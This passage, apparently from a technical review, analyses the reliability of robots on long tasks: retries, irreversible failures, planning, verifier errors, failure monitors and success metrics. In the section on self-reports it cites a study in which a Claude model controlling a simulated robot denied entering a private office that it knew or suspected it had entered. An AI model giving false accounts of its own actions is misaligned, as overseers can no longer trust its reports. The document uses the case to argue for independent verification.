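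In the clearest test, which targeted a single mistake, Amin and colleagues laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts and no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The shirt always started in the same position, so the result shows that practice can remove a specific fault, but not that the robot folds other shirts as reliably.

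A simpler method keeps only the successful attempts. In *Openpi Comet*, Qu, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it for their entry to the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge. They shifted the robot's starting pose at random, let their version of π0.5 attempt each task, and added the successes to the training data. From three rounds of about 8,500 attempts each, they selected 1,469 for training. The partial-credit score on validation trials (the average share of goal conditions met) rose from 0.192 before this training to 0.224 during the challenge. It reached 0.345 after the challenge, once they had improved the balance between tasks.

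Complete successes barely changed between the last two versions. The competition entry completed 14.4% of validation trials and the later version completed 15%, although the team ran out of time to evaluate the competition entry on every task. The validation scores may be inflated because some practice attempts began near the starting states of the validation demonstrations.

Training only on successful attempts produces the least data on the tasks where the robot most needs to improve. If each step works 90% of the time, a robot completes a 26-step task in about 6% of attempts, and a task it never completes provides no training data. The method also discards failed attempts, which may contain many good actions, and copies any poor actions in successful ones. Qu and colleagues considered it too wasteful and suggested using corrections from an expert policy, as in DAgger, or rewards that let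 the robot learn from its failures too.

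## Retrying, replanning and failures that cannot be undone

A robot that notices a failed step can often try it again. Real robots sometimes misjudge whether a step worked, but we assume for now that they notice every failure.

### Two or three attempts per step

Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a failed attempt leaves the scene as it was. The robot fails the step only if all k attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

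P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.9, this gives a success rate of 99% with two attempts and 99.9% with three. A plan of 20 such steps succeeds 12% of the time with one attempt per step, 82% with two and 98% with three. Retrying adds few attempts overall, because most steps succeed the first time. A robot that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts per step on average, or about 22 for the whole plan.

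### Slips and traps

Now suppose that in 10% of trials the robot can't grasp the object at all, perhaps because it lies flat on the table. In the other trials, each attempt works 80% of the time. An engineer who tests single attempts will measure a success rate of 72%, and the retry formula will then overestimate the chance of success over several attempts.

| Attempts | Actual success | Formula with p = 0.72 | Chance that the next attempt works if all these failed |
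|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 92.2% | 21% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 5% |

If a step has a 10% chance of being impossible, repeating the same attempt cannot raise its success rate above 90%. In a plan with 20 such steps, each with an independent chance of being impossible, a robot with unlimited retries would complete the plan 12% of the time. This is the same rate as for a robot that has a 90% chance of success at each step and never retries.

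*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides failures into slips, which repeating the action can fix, and traps, which it can't. Its 40 simulated tasks are built around traps. In one, a key turns only anticlockwise. In another, a card is too thin to pinch from above, so the robot has to slide it to the edge of a board and grasp the part that sticks out. On tasks where the scene was reset after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt 45% of the time. If attempts were independent, it would succeed within three attempts 83% of the time. It did so only 62% of the time when each retry started with no memory of the earlier failures, but 86% of the time when the agent kept its history.

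The history was useful because it let the agent change its method. Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1-Sol a short set of instructions, including one to change at least one physical choice after a failure instead of adjusting speed or force. Its success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%. Every task contains a trap by design, so these results don't indicate how common traps are. In a home, a person would also have to reset the scene before each new attempt.

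The formula also fails on tasks that nobody designed as traps. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 22 long simulated tasks. With the better of two interfaces, GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of subtasks within one try, 43% within two and 50% after five or more. The formula predicts 56% within two tries and 87% within five. The observed shares count subtasks the agent never reached as incomplete, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if Astra had reached only 62% of the subtasks, the lowest share for any agent, the formula would give 49% within two tries and 61% within five. Some retries also never happened, because the agent ran out of time or wrongly believed it had finished.

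The kind of mistake made a large difference to whether a retry succeeded. When Astra had the right approach but missed narrowly, its next try succeeded 33% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol took a wrong approach, it usually repeated it, and its next try succeeded only 2% of the time.

### Getting back to a state worth retrying from

A failed attempt can also make the task harder to complete. *LIBERO-RECOVER* collected 2,178 states in which policies had failed but could still complete the task. On one group of tasks, the VLA π0 recovered 51% of the time when it only had to repeat the action and 22% when the object had moved slightly. It recovered 6% of the time when it first had to put an object back in place, and 3% when something else now blocked the way. Policies often repeated a failed action until they had created one of these harder cases.

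Other tests also found low recovery rates. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, π0.5 recovered from 31% of failures partway through a task, and the much smaller SmolVLA from 3%. In *VLCP* (2026), a model rewrites the robot's control program during a trial, and the system recovered in 27% of trials with a failure.

The arm's position is easier to restore than the scene. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, added a small network that predicts when a trial is going to fail. A controller then retraces the arm's recent motion, reopening the gripper if it had closed, but does not put back objects the arm knocked aside. The unchanged policy then tries again. On long simulated tasks, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5.

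All these trials had twice the usual time limit. Doubling the limit without backtracking added 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. For π0.5, the extra time therefore helped more than the backtracking.

### Failures that end the task

No movement of the arm can repair a broken glass. To include such failures, let each attempt have three possible outcomes: success with probability s, a recoverable failure with probability r, and an irreversible failure with probability u. The three add up to 1. If the robot retries after every recoverable failure, it succeeds on its first attempt with probability s, on its second with probability rs, on its third with probability r²s, and so on. Its eventual chance of success is

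s + rs + r²s + ... = s / (1 − r) = s / (s + u)

With s = 0.80, r = 0.18 and u = 0.02, the probability of eventually completing a step is 0.80/0.82, or about 0.976. The probability of completing 20 steps is then 61%. The table compares this robot with one that also succeeds in 80% of attempts but can recover from every failure.

| Attempts allowed per step | 20-step success, all failures recoverable | 20-step success, u = 0.02 |
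|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 54.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 61.0% |

Irreversible failures limit the plan's chance of success, even though they make up only a tenth of all failures in this example. Raising s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.80 to 0.90 by removing recoverable failures would increase the plan's chance of success from 61% to 64%. Halving u, the chance that an attempt fails irreversibly, from 0.02 to 0.01 while leaving s at 0.80 would increase the plan's chance of success to 78%.

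*Stow* (2025) reports how often each of the three outcomes occurred with a physical robot that packs items into fabric storage pods in an e-commerce warehouse. People checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts. The robot packed the item properly in 85.9% of them. In 9.3%, it kept hold of the item and returned it for another try. The remaining 4.8% were defects. Items fell on the floor in 3.8% of all attempts and were damaged in 0.2%.

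If every defect counts as irreversible, each item in the model has a 94.7% chance of ending up properly packed, and the robot has a 33% chance of packing 20 in a row without a defect. If only damage counts, because a person can pick up fallen items, the figures are 99.7% and 94%. The calculation assumes that a returned item is no harder to pack than a new one, which is probably too optimistic. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) makes a similar distinction for robots that pick items from containers. An undamaged item that stays in its container is easy to retry, while one that falls to the ground may need a person's help or get in the way of other robots.

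Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured irreversible outcomes in simulation. Their examples include a burnt-out joint, scattered grains, torn cloth and a box that the robot tapes shut before filling it. In one experiment, a robot arm learned by trial and error to push an object across a table, and nobody reset the scene during training. As the target moved closer to the table's edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects still went over the edge just as often, but none ended up out of reach.

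The shelf works almost by definition, but it shows that u depends on the room as well as the robot. Better warnings helped much less. In a further test, the object started near the edge and was already sliding outwards. A learned monitor predicted the falls accurately, but the arm couldn't reach round to block the object. In the most dangerous setting tested, 95% of runs ended in a fall, with or without the monitor's intervention.

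### Time, wear and time limits

Retries take time, and a failed attempt can take longer than a successful one. When the warehouse robot put an item straight into free space, a success took 11 seconds on average, while an attempt that ended with the robot returning the item took 18. When the robot first had to push other items aside, a success took 14 seconds, but only two thirds of these attempts worked. Including the time spent on failed attempts, each packed item took about 23 seconds.

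Retries also wear out the gripper and joints. With r = 0.18, the robot averages 1.22 attempts at each step it starts, so its gripper closes about a fifth more often than it would without retries.

A time limit can make a recoverable failure final. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p = 0.9, every failure is recoverable, and all attempts take equally long. If the robot has time for exactly 20 attempts, it finishes 12% of the time. Two spare attempts, usable at any step, raise this to 62%, and five raise it to 97%.

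Benchmarks don't always allow retries. For the long tasks that Landeg and Tambe used, the usual time limit can be as little as 15 control steps (less than a second) above the length of the longest human demonstration. Trials can also end before time runs out. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation*, the agent stopped with simulated time remaining in 79% of failed trials, because it had reached a cap on planning turns, given up or wrongly declared success.

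### Planning for uncertain outcomes

If retrying doesn't work, the robot can replan by choosing a new sequence of steps from the state the failure left. FF-Replan, an influential planning program, treats the most likely outcome of each action as certain, finds the shortest plan on that assumption, and follows it until something unexpected happens, then plans again. *POrTAL* (2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a robot looking for a cup that may be on a desk or a kitchen table. FF-Replan will generally send the robot to the desk first, then back to the kitchen if the cup isn't there. A planner that considered both possibilities would have the robot check the table on its way to the desk.

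Such a planner can represent the task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions, the cost of each action and the probability of each result. Let P(x) be the best achievable chance of reaching the goal from state x. It is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere

P(x) = maxₐ Σ T(x, a, y) × P(y)

where T(x, a, y) is the probability that action a leads from x to y, and the sum covers all possible next states y. A state with P(x) = 0, such as one in which the only cup is broken, is a dead end.

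Planners often minimise expected cost instead, with cost measured in time or energy. The standard version of this method requires a plan that is certain to reach the goal. If every plan might end in a dead end, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so the planner can't choose between them. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes two remedies. A planner can assign a finite penalty to failure, which suits someone who would lose only the price of a ticket by missing a concert. Or it can maximise the chance of success first and use cost only to choose among plans that are equally likely to succeed, as a climber on Everest might, since failure there may mean death.

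These two rules can lead a robot to handle a glass differently. Suppose a quick grasp takes 5 seconds and breaks the glass 2% of the time, while a careful one takes 30 seconds and breaks it 0.5% of the time. If breaking the glass adds a penalty of D seconds, the expected totals are 5 + 0.02D and 30 + 0.005D seconds. The careful grasp is better if D is more than about 1,670 seconds, or 28 minutes. A robot that puts the chance of success first would choose the careful grasp even if it took an hour. Kolobov and colleagues show that the two rules agree once the penalty is high enough.

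Versions of the probability-first rule also differ in how they count the cost of failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) contrasts a version that ignores this cost with one that counts it until the goal becomes unreachable. The second version seems more sensible for household work, because a robot that spends an hour on a task before breaking the glass has wasted that hour.

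The warehouse robot's planner maximises the expected number of items packed per hour. When it used learned estimates of each attempt's success and duration, the rate rose from 308 to 326 items an hour. But its formula has only two outcomes, success and failure, so apart from the time taken, dropping an item on the floor lowers the score no more than returning it for another try. The robot also went ahead when an elastic band still covered part of the opening, because finishing took only one to four more seconds and 60% of these attempts succeeded. The reported figures imply that the robot dropped an item in about 15% of them, roughly four times the overall rate. The developers plan to change this behaviour.

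### Three risky steps or six safer ones

A planner that picks the shortest plan can pick one that is less likely to succeed than a longer plan. A plan with three steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds 73% of the time, while a plan with six steps that each succeed 97% of the time succeeds 83% of the time. The planner in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* therefore compares plans by their estimated chance of success multiplied by the chance that they satisfy the instruction.

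Retries can reverse the ranking, though. If 1% of attempts at any step fail irreversibly and the robot can keep retrying after any other failure, the short plan succeeds with probability (0.90/0.91)³, or 97%, and the long one with probability (0.97/0.98)⁶, or 94%. The short plan fails more often per attempt but usually needs fewer attempts, so it has fewer chances to fail irreversibly. Engineers therefore can't tell which plan is better from single-attempt success rates alone.

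They also need accurate rates. *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing* (2026) reports a test on a real robot whose movements began after a delay. A model that ignored the delay predicted 99% success for 35 launches it rated safe, but only 63% succeeded. A model that accounted for the delay predicted 56%. Logs from earlier work can supply better estimates. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* uses the estimated failure rate of each transition to identify where an extra camera check would be worthwhile.

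### Replanning after injected failures

*From Failures to Supervision* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested replanning in DynamicEnvPlan, a simulated household where a program deliberately disrupts the robot's work, for example by making an action fail or closing a door that the robot needs open. A small vision-language model chose the steps. It completed 7 of 21 test tasks before training on examples that included recoveries, and 16 afterwards. The researchers grouped the tasks by the length of a reference plan, counting the final declaration that the task is done as a step.

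| Steps in the reference plan | Tasks | Completed before training | Completed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 13 | 7 (54%) | 10 (77%) |
| 4–5 | 4 | 0 | 3 (75%) |
| 6–9 | 4 | 0 | 3 (75%) |

After training, success hardly seems to depend on plan length, but groups of four tasks are too small to establish this. A 90% success rate per step would fit the result for the short plans, and the product rule would then predict a success rate of about 45% for plans of seven or eight steps. At that rate, a robot would complete at least three of four tasks about a quarter of the time.

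The design also limits what the experiment can show about how failures accumulate. The program aimed for two disturbances per trial whatever the plan's length, so longer plans had fewer disturbances per step. It also injected only recoverable disturbances and no irreversible failures. Within those limits, the trained model recovered from 26 of 35 disturbances, 24 of them at its next decision. On the 16 tasks it completed both with and without disturbances, the disturbances added only 1.4 to 2 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no such training, also completed 76% of the test tasks.

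### Cracking the egg first

The order of steps changes how much work a failure wastes, even though it doesn't change the product of their success rates. A robot might make batter in five steps of one minute each. Four always work, but when it cracks an egg into the bowl, it drops in some shell 30% of the time and has to start again. If it cracks the egg last, a successful batch takes 7.1 minutes on average. If it cracks the egg first, the average falls to 5.4 minutes, because shell in the bowl no longer ruins four minutes of earlier work.

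Better still, the robot could crack the egg into a separate cup. A bad egg would then delay it by one minute at any point in the recipe. The warehouse robot can also reverse a mistake. After making space for an item, it measures the gap and releases the item only if it should fit. Its gripper has small conveyor belts that can pull the item back in if it hits something. Xie and colleagues likewise instructed their agent to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements before doing anything it couldn't undo.

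Some steps are hard to reverse even when they succeed. Taping a box shut is easy, for example, but the robot should do it last, after checking the contents. Where the task allows, a robot should therefore schedule risky steps early and leave those that are hard to reverse until late in the plan.

### When to ask a person

Sometimes no retry or new plan will help. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes such cases among its simulated failures, such as those where the object is missing, the robot does not know the object's name, or the container is already full. A person could solve many of these problems with a few words or a small movement.

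The example of the ungraspable object gives a rough rule for when to ask for help. Suppose an attempt takes 20 seconds and asking for help is as bad as a delay of H seconds. If the next attempt works with probability q, it saves qH seconds on average, so it is worth making only if H is greater than 20/q. After one failure, q is 51%, and the robot should try again if H is more than 39 seconds. After two failures the threshold is 94 seconds, and after three it is more than six minutes. The robot should therefore ask sooner if the helper is standing next to it than if the helper is in another building.

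If a failure would be irreversible, the robot has to ask for help before it acts. If a grasp breaks the glass 2% of the time, spending one minute on help that removes the risk is worthwhile when a broken glass is worse than losing 50 minutes.

A request for help can also prevent later requests. In *Recova* (2026), an agent first tries the recoveries it already has and asks a person only if none succeeds. The person's demonstration solves the immediate problem and becomes training data for future recoveries. Four robot workstations collect this experience in parallel.

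## Judging whether a step succeeded

A robot retries a step, changes its plan or asks for help only if the verifier, which judges whether each step succeeded, detects a failure. The verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false success is a failed step judged successful, such as a missed grasp that looks fine because the fingers hide the gap. The robot then continues with an empty hand, even if it has retries left. A false failure is a successful step judged failed.

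### The retry formula with an imperfect verifier

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a harness meant to give robots an equivalent of the code a software command returns when it finishes. A harness is the software that lets a general-purpose model call a robot's skills as tools and read the results. In Thea, a second model checks each manipulation, and the researchers derive a formula for how much such a check is worth.

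Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the verifier judges it correctly with probability α, whether it succeeded or failed. The robot moves on if the verifier judges the attempt a success and tries again if not, up to k attempts. The table shows the four possible outcomes of one attempt when p = 0.8 and α = 0.93.

| Attempt | Verdict | Probability | Example | The robot then |
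|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Success | pα | 74.4% | moves on, correctly |
| Succeeds | Failure | p(1 − α) | 5.6% | retries needlessly |
| Fails | Failure | (1 − p)α | 18.6% | retries, correctly |
| Fails | Success | (1 − p)(1 − α) | 1.4% | moves on, wrongly |

The two verdicts of failure together give the chance of a retry:

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

which is 24.2% here. For the robot to complete the step on attempt j, all j − 1 earlier attempts must have led to a retry, and attempt j must both succeed and pass the check. The chance of this is rʲ⁻¹ × pα. Adding these chances over k attempts gives

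P(step succeeds) = pα × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

If the verifier is never wrong, α = 1 and r = 1 − p, so the formula reduces to the one for a robot that notices every failure.

With p = 0.8, α = 0.93 and up to five attempts, each step succeeds 98.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that a five-step plan then succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 33% for an open-loop plan. Over 20 steps, the same calculation gives 68% with checking and about 1% without. A perfect verifier would give 99%, so nearly all the remaining failures come from the verifier's mistakes. Allowing unlimited attempts would raise the 68% only to 69%.

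Checking doesn't always help. The formula counts a step as failed if the verifier approves none of the allowed attempts, even if the last one worked. With one attempt allowed, checking therefore lowers a step's success rate from 80% to 74%. A robot whose verifier guesses at random never does better than one following an open-loop plan, however many attempts it gets.

### Why false successes matter more

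A single accuracy figure hides the difference between the two kinds of error. Let FS be the chance that the verifier judges a failed attempt successful, and FF the chance that it judges a successful attempt failed. On each attempt, the robot moves on correctly with probability p(1 − FF), moves on wrongly with probability (1 − p)FS, and otherwise tries again. With no limit on attempts, it eventually moves on, and the chance that it does so correctly is

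ceiling = p(1 − FF) / [p(1 − FF) + (1 − p)FS]

This ceiling is also the share of success verdicts that are correct. More retries can bring a step's success rate closer to the ceiling but never above it. The ceiling is 100% if FS is zero, even for a verifier that often rejects good work, and below 100% otherwise, even if the verifier recognises every success.

The next table uses p = 0.8 and up to five attempts per step.

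| False successes (FS) | False failures (FF) | Step success | 20-step success | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.97% | 99% | 1.25 |
| 0% | 7% | 99.9% | 98% | 1.34 |
| 7% | 0% | 98.3% | 70% | 1.23 |
| 0% | 20% | 99.4% | 89% | 1.55 |
| 20% | 0% | 95.2% | 38% | 1.19 |

A false failure leads to an extra attempt, which usually succeeds, but a false success ends the attempts while the step is still undone. False successes do more harm when the skill is weak, because the verifier has more failures to miss. With a false-success rate (FS) of 7% and no false failures, the ceiling on the step's success rate is 98% for a skill that works 80% of the time, but 86% for one that works 30% of the time.

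Making the verifier stricter can therefore raise the plan's success rate. Suppose the robot moves on only when two checks agree that the step succeeded, and each check is wrong 7% of the time, both when the step succeeded and when it failed. If their errors are independent, FS falls to 0.5% and FF rises to 13.5%. The 20-step success rate rises from 68% to 92%, while the average number of attempts per step rises only from 1.3 to 1.4. Two checks of the same blocked camera view would make the same mistakes, though, so the second should use a different view or a touch sensor.

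### Thea's errors at 90 checkpoints

Thea's software automatically runs a verifier, the vision-language model Qwen3.7-Plus, after every manipulation. The verifier receives the current camera images and a short description of how the scene should look if the skill worked, but not the reasoning of the model that chose the skill (GPT-5.5 in the main experiments). It returns a verdict and a reason. After one failed grasp, for example, it reported that the bottle was still on the table and that the robot had stopped too far away to reach it.

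To measure the verifier's accuracy, Wang and colleagues took 90 checkpoints from trials on three robots. Thirty came after a success, 30 after a failure from which the robot hadn't recovered, and 30 during an action. Two people labelled each checkpoint using the full recording. The verifier recognised all 30 successes, but it also mistook 2 of the 30 failures (6.7%) and 4 of the 30 unfinished actions (13.3%) for successes.

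The 0.93 in the worked example is the average accuracy over all three groups, and the formula applies it to both successes and failures. Using the measured rates instead, with FS at 6.7% and FF at zero, gives success rates of 92% for five steps and 72% for 20. But the FS rate is based on only two errors in 30, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%, which corresponds to 20-step success rates from 95% down to 34%. The value of p is also an assumption, based on what the best current policies achieve on single steps.

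The formula leaves out the errors on unfinished actions. A trained policy gives no signal when it has finished, so Thea checks it at intervals and stops it when the verifier reports success. If each check of an unfinished action had an independent 13.3% chance of a false success, three checks would cut the action short 35% of the time. False successes probably cluster near the end of an action, when it looks almost complete, so the real figure may be lower. Even so, checking more often increases the chance of stopping a good action too early.

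### Is the formula a lower bound?

Wang and colleagues call their formula a lower bound on the benefit of a well-designed harness because it assumes that every retry has the same chance of success and that the plan is fixed. Thea, however, can use the reported cause of a failure to improve the next attempt, for instance by moving the robot closer, and can replan if a door turns out to be closed. Another reason, which they don't mention, is that a false success can sometimes be corrected, because a later camera image may show that the cup is still on the shelf.

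A robot that repeats the same action unchanged may keep failing, so the formula is a lower bound only if adapting helps more than persistent causes of failure hurt. Suppose a step is impossible 10% of the time, and otherwise each attempt works 89% of the time. A test of single attempts would still give p = 0.8. With the verifier from the worked example and five attempts, the robot would complete the step 89% of the time, not 98%. It would finish five steps 56% of the time instead of 91%, and 20 steps 10% of the time instead of 68%. Each attempt at an impossible step also has a 7% chance of being wrongly judged a success, which adds up to 30% over five attempts.

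The retry experiments described earlier suggest that either effect can be stronger. On Xie and colleagues' trap tasks, GPT-6 Astra did much worse than expected from independent retries when it had no memory of its failures, and slightly better than expected when it remembered them.

The verifier's errors can also persist across attempts. Suppose a shelf edge blocks the camera in 7% of steps, so the verifier judges every attempt at those steps a failure, but it makes no other mistakes. With p = 0.8 and up to five attempts per step, the robot would finish a 20-step plan 23% of the time, compared with 98% if the false failures were scattered at random. If the blocked view instead made every attempt look successful, the robot would accept its first attempt on those steps, right or wrong, and would finish the plan 75% of the time. Persistent false failures can therefore do more damage than persistent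 false successes. However, they are easier for a person to fix, because the robot stops at the affected step and a quick look may show that it is already done.

A retry can also undo a success. The formula assumes that a retry after a false failure starts over, with the earlier success lost but no further harm done. This is too pessimistic for opening a cupboard, since a second attempt will probably leave the door open. It may be too optimistic for grasping, because the skill begins by opening the gripper, and a robot already holding a glass will drop it. In the worked example, 5.6% of attempts end in a false failure. If half of these retries ruin the task, the success rate falls from 91% to 76% for five steps and from 68% to 33% for 20.

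Thea's verifier produced no false failures in the test, so this may rarely happen. But a verifier that wrongly reports failure on 7% of successful steps would still judge 30 successes correctly about one time in nine. The formula seems more useful as a rough estimate, which could be too high or too low, than as a lower bound.

### Thea at three levels of difficulty

Wang and colleagues compared Thea with five other systems on the Astribot S1, a wheeled humanoid with two arms.

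| Level | Task | Trials per system |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Put one object from a table into a basket | 20 |
| L2 | Put every object on the table into the basket | 20 |
| L3 | Fetch a named object from one table and deliver it to another | 15 |

Thea had the highest success rate at all three levels. The systems' success rates were similar on L1 and differed more on the harder tasks, as one would expect if failures accumulate and Thea repairs some of them. People judged the trials from recordings, so the verifier's false successes couldn't inflate the results.

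Three of the other systems were policies trained on 200 demonstrations per task, and they could not detect a failed grasp partway through. One of the three doesn't take written instructions, so it was not tested on L3. The fourth system chose skills one at a time without judging whether the last one had succeeded, and the fifth wrote a control program and revised it using text feedback about the scene. These last two used the same skills and the same decision model as Thea, so better motor skills can't explain Thea's lead over them.

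However, none of the five systems was Thea with its verifier switched off, so the comparison can't separate the verifier's contribution from those of Thea's memory and its running record of where objects are. When a grasp passes the verifier's check, the software updates that record to show the object as held by the robot and no longer at its old location. If the grasp actually failed, later decisions can then be based on a wrong record. With 15 to 20 trials per system, a single trial changes a success rate by five to seven percentage points.

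### Detecting failure while a step is running

Checking a step only after it ends is too late if the arm has already swept a glass off the table. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* presents Sentinel, which runs two monitors during a step, one for erratic motion and one for lack of progress.

The monitor for erratic motion uses the overlap between successive action chunks. Suppose a policy predicts 16 actions, executes eight of them and then predicts 16 more. The last eight actions of the first prediction cover the same moments as the first eight of the second, and in normal operation the two should broadly agree. If the predictions keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the policy is probably failing. But two single predictions can differ by chance, because the policy uses random numbers and both routes may be good. The monitor therefore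 draws a batch of predictions each time and compares the distributions of the overlapping actions. It adds up the differences over the trial and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Agia sets this threshold using only successful trials, at the value that 95% of them stay below. He proves that such a threshold limits false alarms in new successful trials, provided they come from the same conditions as the old ones. The limit can't be very tight with little data. The real-robot test used ten successful trials for calibration, and a new successful trial has a one in eleven chance of scoring higher than all ten, so even a threshold at the highest of those scores would give about 9% false alarms.

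A robot can also fail while behaving consistently, for instance by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To detect this, Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video so far, the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing to make progress. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is fast enough to detect a stalled robot but too slow to prevent a glass from falling. The model needed the video, because with only a single image, it classed every successful trial of a simulated box-closing task as a failure.

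On that task, the consistency monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful trials. In tests where robots mostly failed by stalling or drifting off, it caught only 44% of failures. Adding the video model increased the detection rate to 93%, but also increased the false alarm rate by about seven percentage points.

Agia also tested methods that raise an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded 41% of the time, but three of these methods raised an alarm during every success. Failure is more likely in an unfamiliar scene, but a robot that stops at every such scene will abandon many tasks it could have finished.

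In Sentinel's real-world test, a robot tried to push a chair, succeeding in ten trials and failing in ten. The consistency monitor detected eight of the failures and raised one false alarm, while the video model detected nine and raised none. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm.

Ten of the 11 alarms were therefore correct, but that proportion was high only because half the trials were failures. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, a monitor with the same error rates would raise 50 correct alarms and 95 false ones in 1,000 trials. Over a plan of 20 successful steps, a 10% false alarm rate per step would give an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore trigger a minor response, such as a pause and a second look, rather than end the task immediately. Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them, so its alarm may come too late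 to prevent an irreversible one.

### Checks in a behaviour tree

The smoothie-making robot in *From Dialogue to Execution* follows a plan, written as a behaviour tree, that pairs each action with a condition to check, such as whether the strawberry is in the blender. A vision-language model receives images from just before and just after the action and answers yes or no to whether the condition is met. If the answer is still no after the third attempt, the robot notifies a member of staff.

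The paper recommends that the check return failure when the result is uncertain. A false failure uses up at most the remaining attempts, whereas nothing limits the damage from a false success, because the robot continues with a condition unmet. This reasoning works for closing the blender lid but less well for adding fruit, because the customer specifies the number of pieces and a false failure would make the robot add one too many. The researchers didn't measure how often the check was wrong.

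Even occasional false successes would matter for the weakest action, putting the strawberry in the blender, which the robot managed in three of ten attempts. At that rate, with a perfect check, the robot would have a 66% chance of succeeding within three attempts and 88% within six. With the false success rate measured for Thea, those chances fall to 62% and 80%. The loss grows with the number of attempts because the check could mistake failure for success after each failed attempt. The paper's estimate for the whole smoothie task, about 34%, assumes perfect checks and independent attempts.

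### Asking the model that did the work

Thea's designers chose not to have the model that controls the robot judge whether its own step worked, although that would be simpler. They cited research that found language models to be unreliable and biased judges of their own output.

In a December 2026 study for Anthropic, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both in writing and in control of a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 simulations of one robot scenario, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, even though it knew or suspected that it had.

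The study points to two separate weaknesses in self-reports. If a model misreads its surroundings, as these models often did, it may act wrongly and then mistakenly report success, because the same misreading hides the error. An independent verifier can catch this if it reads the image correctly. In the office scenario, the model had reason to think it had entered the forbidden room and still denied it, so better perception alone wouldn't have made the report true. Like the knife count, the 62% comes from scenarios designed to bring out failures, so it isn't an estimate of how often a household robot would give a false report. A model may also report a missed grasp more truthfully than it reports entering a forbidden room.

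A policy's written plan can also fail to match its motions. In *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026), researchers edited the internal activity of G0.5, a VLA that produces a written plan as well as actions. Some edits made the plan name the other arm without switching the motion to that arm. The researchers induced this mismatch and ran no robot, so the experiment doesn't establish that it occurs in ordinary use. Still, a monitor that reads only the plan could be wrong about which arm will move.

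A poor self-report can still be useful. Suppose a model reports half of its failures as successes but never reports a success as a failure. With p = 0.8 and up to five attempts per step, it would finish a 20-step plan 9% of the time, compared with 1% for an open-loop plan and 72% with the error rates measured for Thea's verifier. In this example, every reported failure is real, so the robot can retry without further evidence. When the model reports success, the robot should look for independent evidence, such as a gripper sensor that registers the weight of the cup.

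## What a success rate on a long task measures

Robotics papers report success on long tasks in four main ways. The full-task success rate is the share of trials in which the robot meets every required goal condition. A partial-credit score is the share of goal conditions the robot meets, averaged over trials. Some benchmarks count how many subtasks the robot completes before its first failure. Others test single skills, each from a prepared starting state. Which of two robots scores better can depend on the measure.

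### Two robots clear a table

Suppose robots A and B each get ten trials at putting away a cup, a plate, a fork, some bread and a jar of jam, in that order. Each item is one goal condition. Robot A puts everything away in five trials. In the other five, its arm stalls at the cup and it gets no further. Robot B never stalls, but it puts everything away in just one trial. It misses only the cup in five trials, only the fork in two and only the jam in two.

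| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-task success | 50% | 10% |
| Partial credit | 50% | 82% |
| Items put away before the first failure | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average success of the five skills, tested alone | 90% | 82% |

The last row assumes that each skill works as often alone as it did in the trials. Robot A's cup skill then succeeds half the time and its other four always succeed. The average is 90%, which hides the one bad skill.

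Robot A leads on three measures, and B leads on partial credit by 32 percentage points. Which robot is more useful depends on who finishes the job. Over ten trials each, A leaves a person 25 items to put away and B leaves nine. But the person has nothing left to put away after five of A's trials and only one of B's.

### How BEHAVIOR scores a trial

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, the simulated household competition, reports full-task success and a partial-credit score called the Q-score. If there is more than one way to meet the goal, the scoring program uses the one the robot came closest to. The organisers average the Q-scores over the trials of each task and then over the tasks. They rank teams by this average because, according to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*, it is smoother and more reliable than a success rate that counts only complete tasks.

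A completed trial scores 1, so the Q-score has two parts. If S is the full-task success rate and F is the average score of the failed trials, then

Q = S + (1 − S) × F

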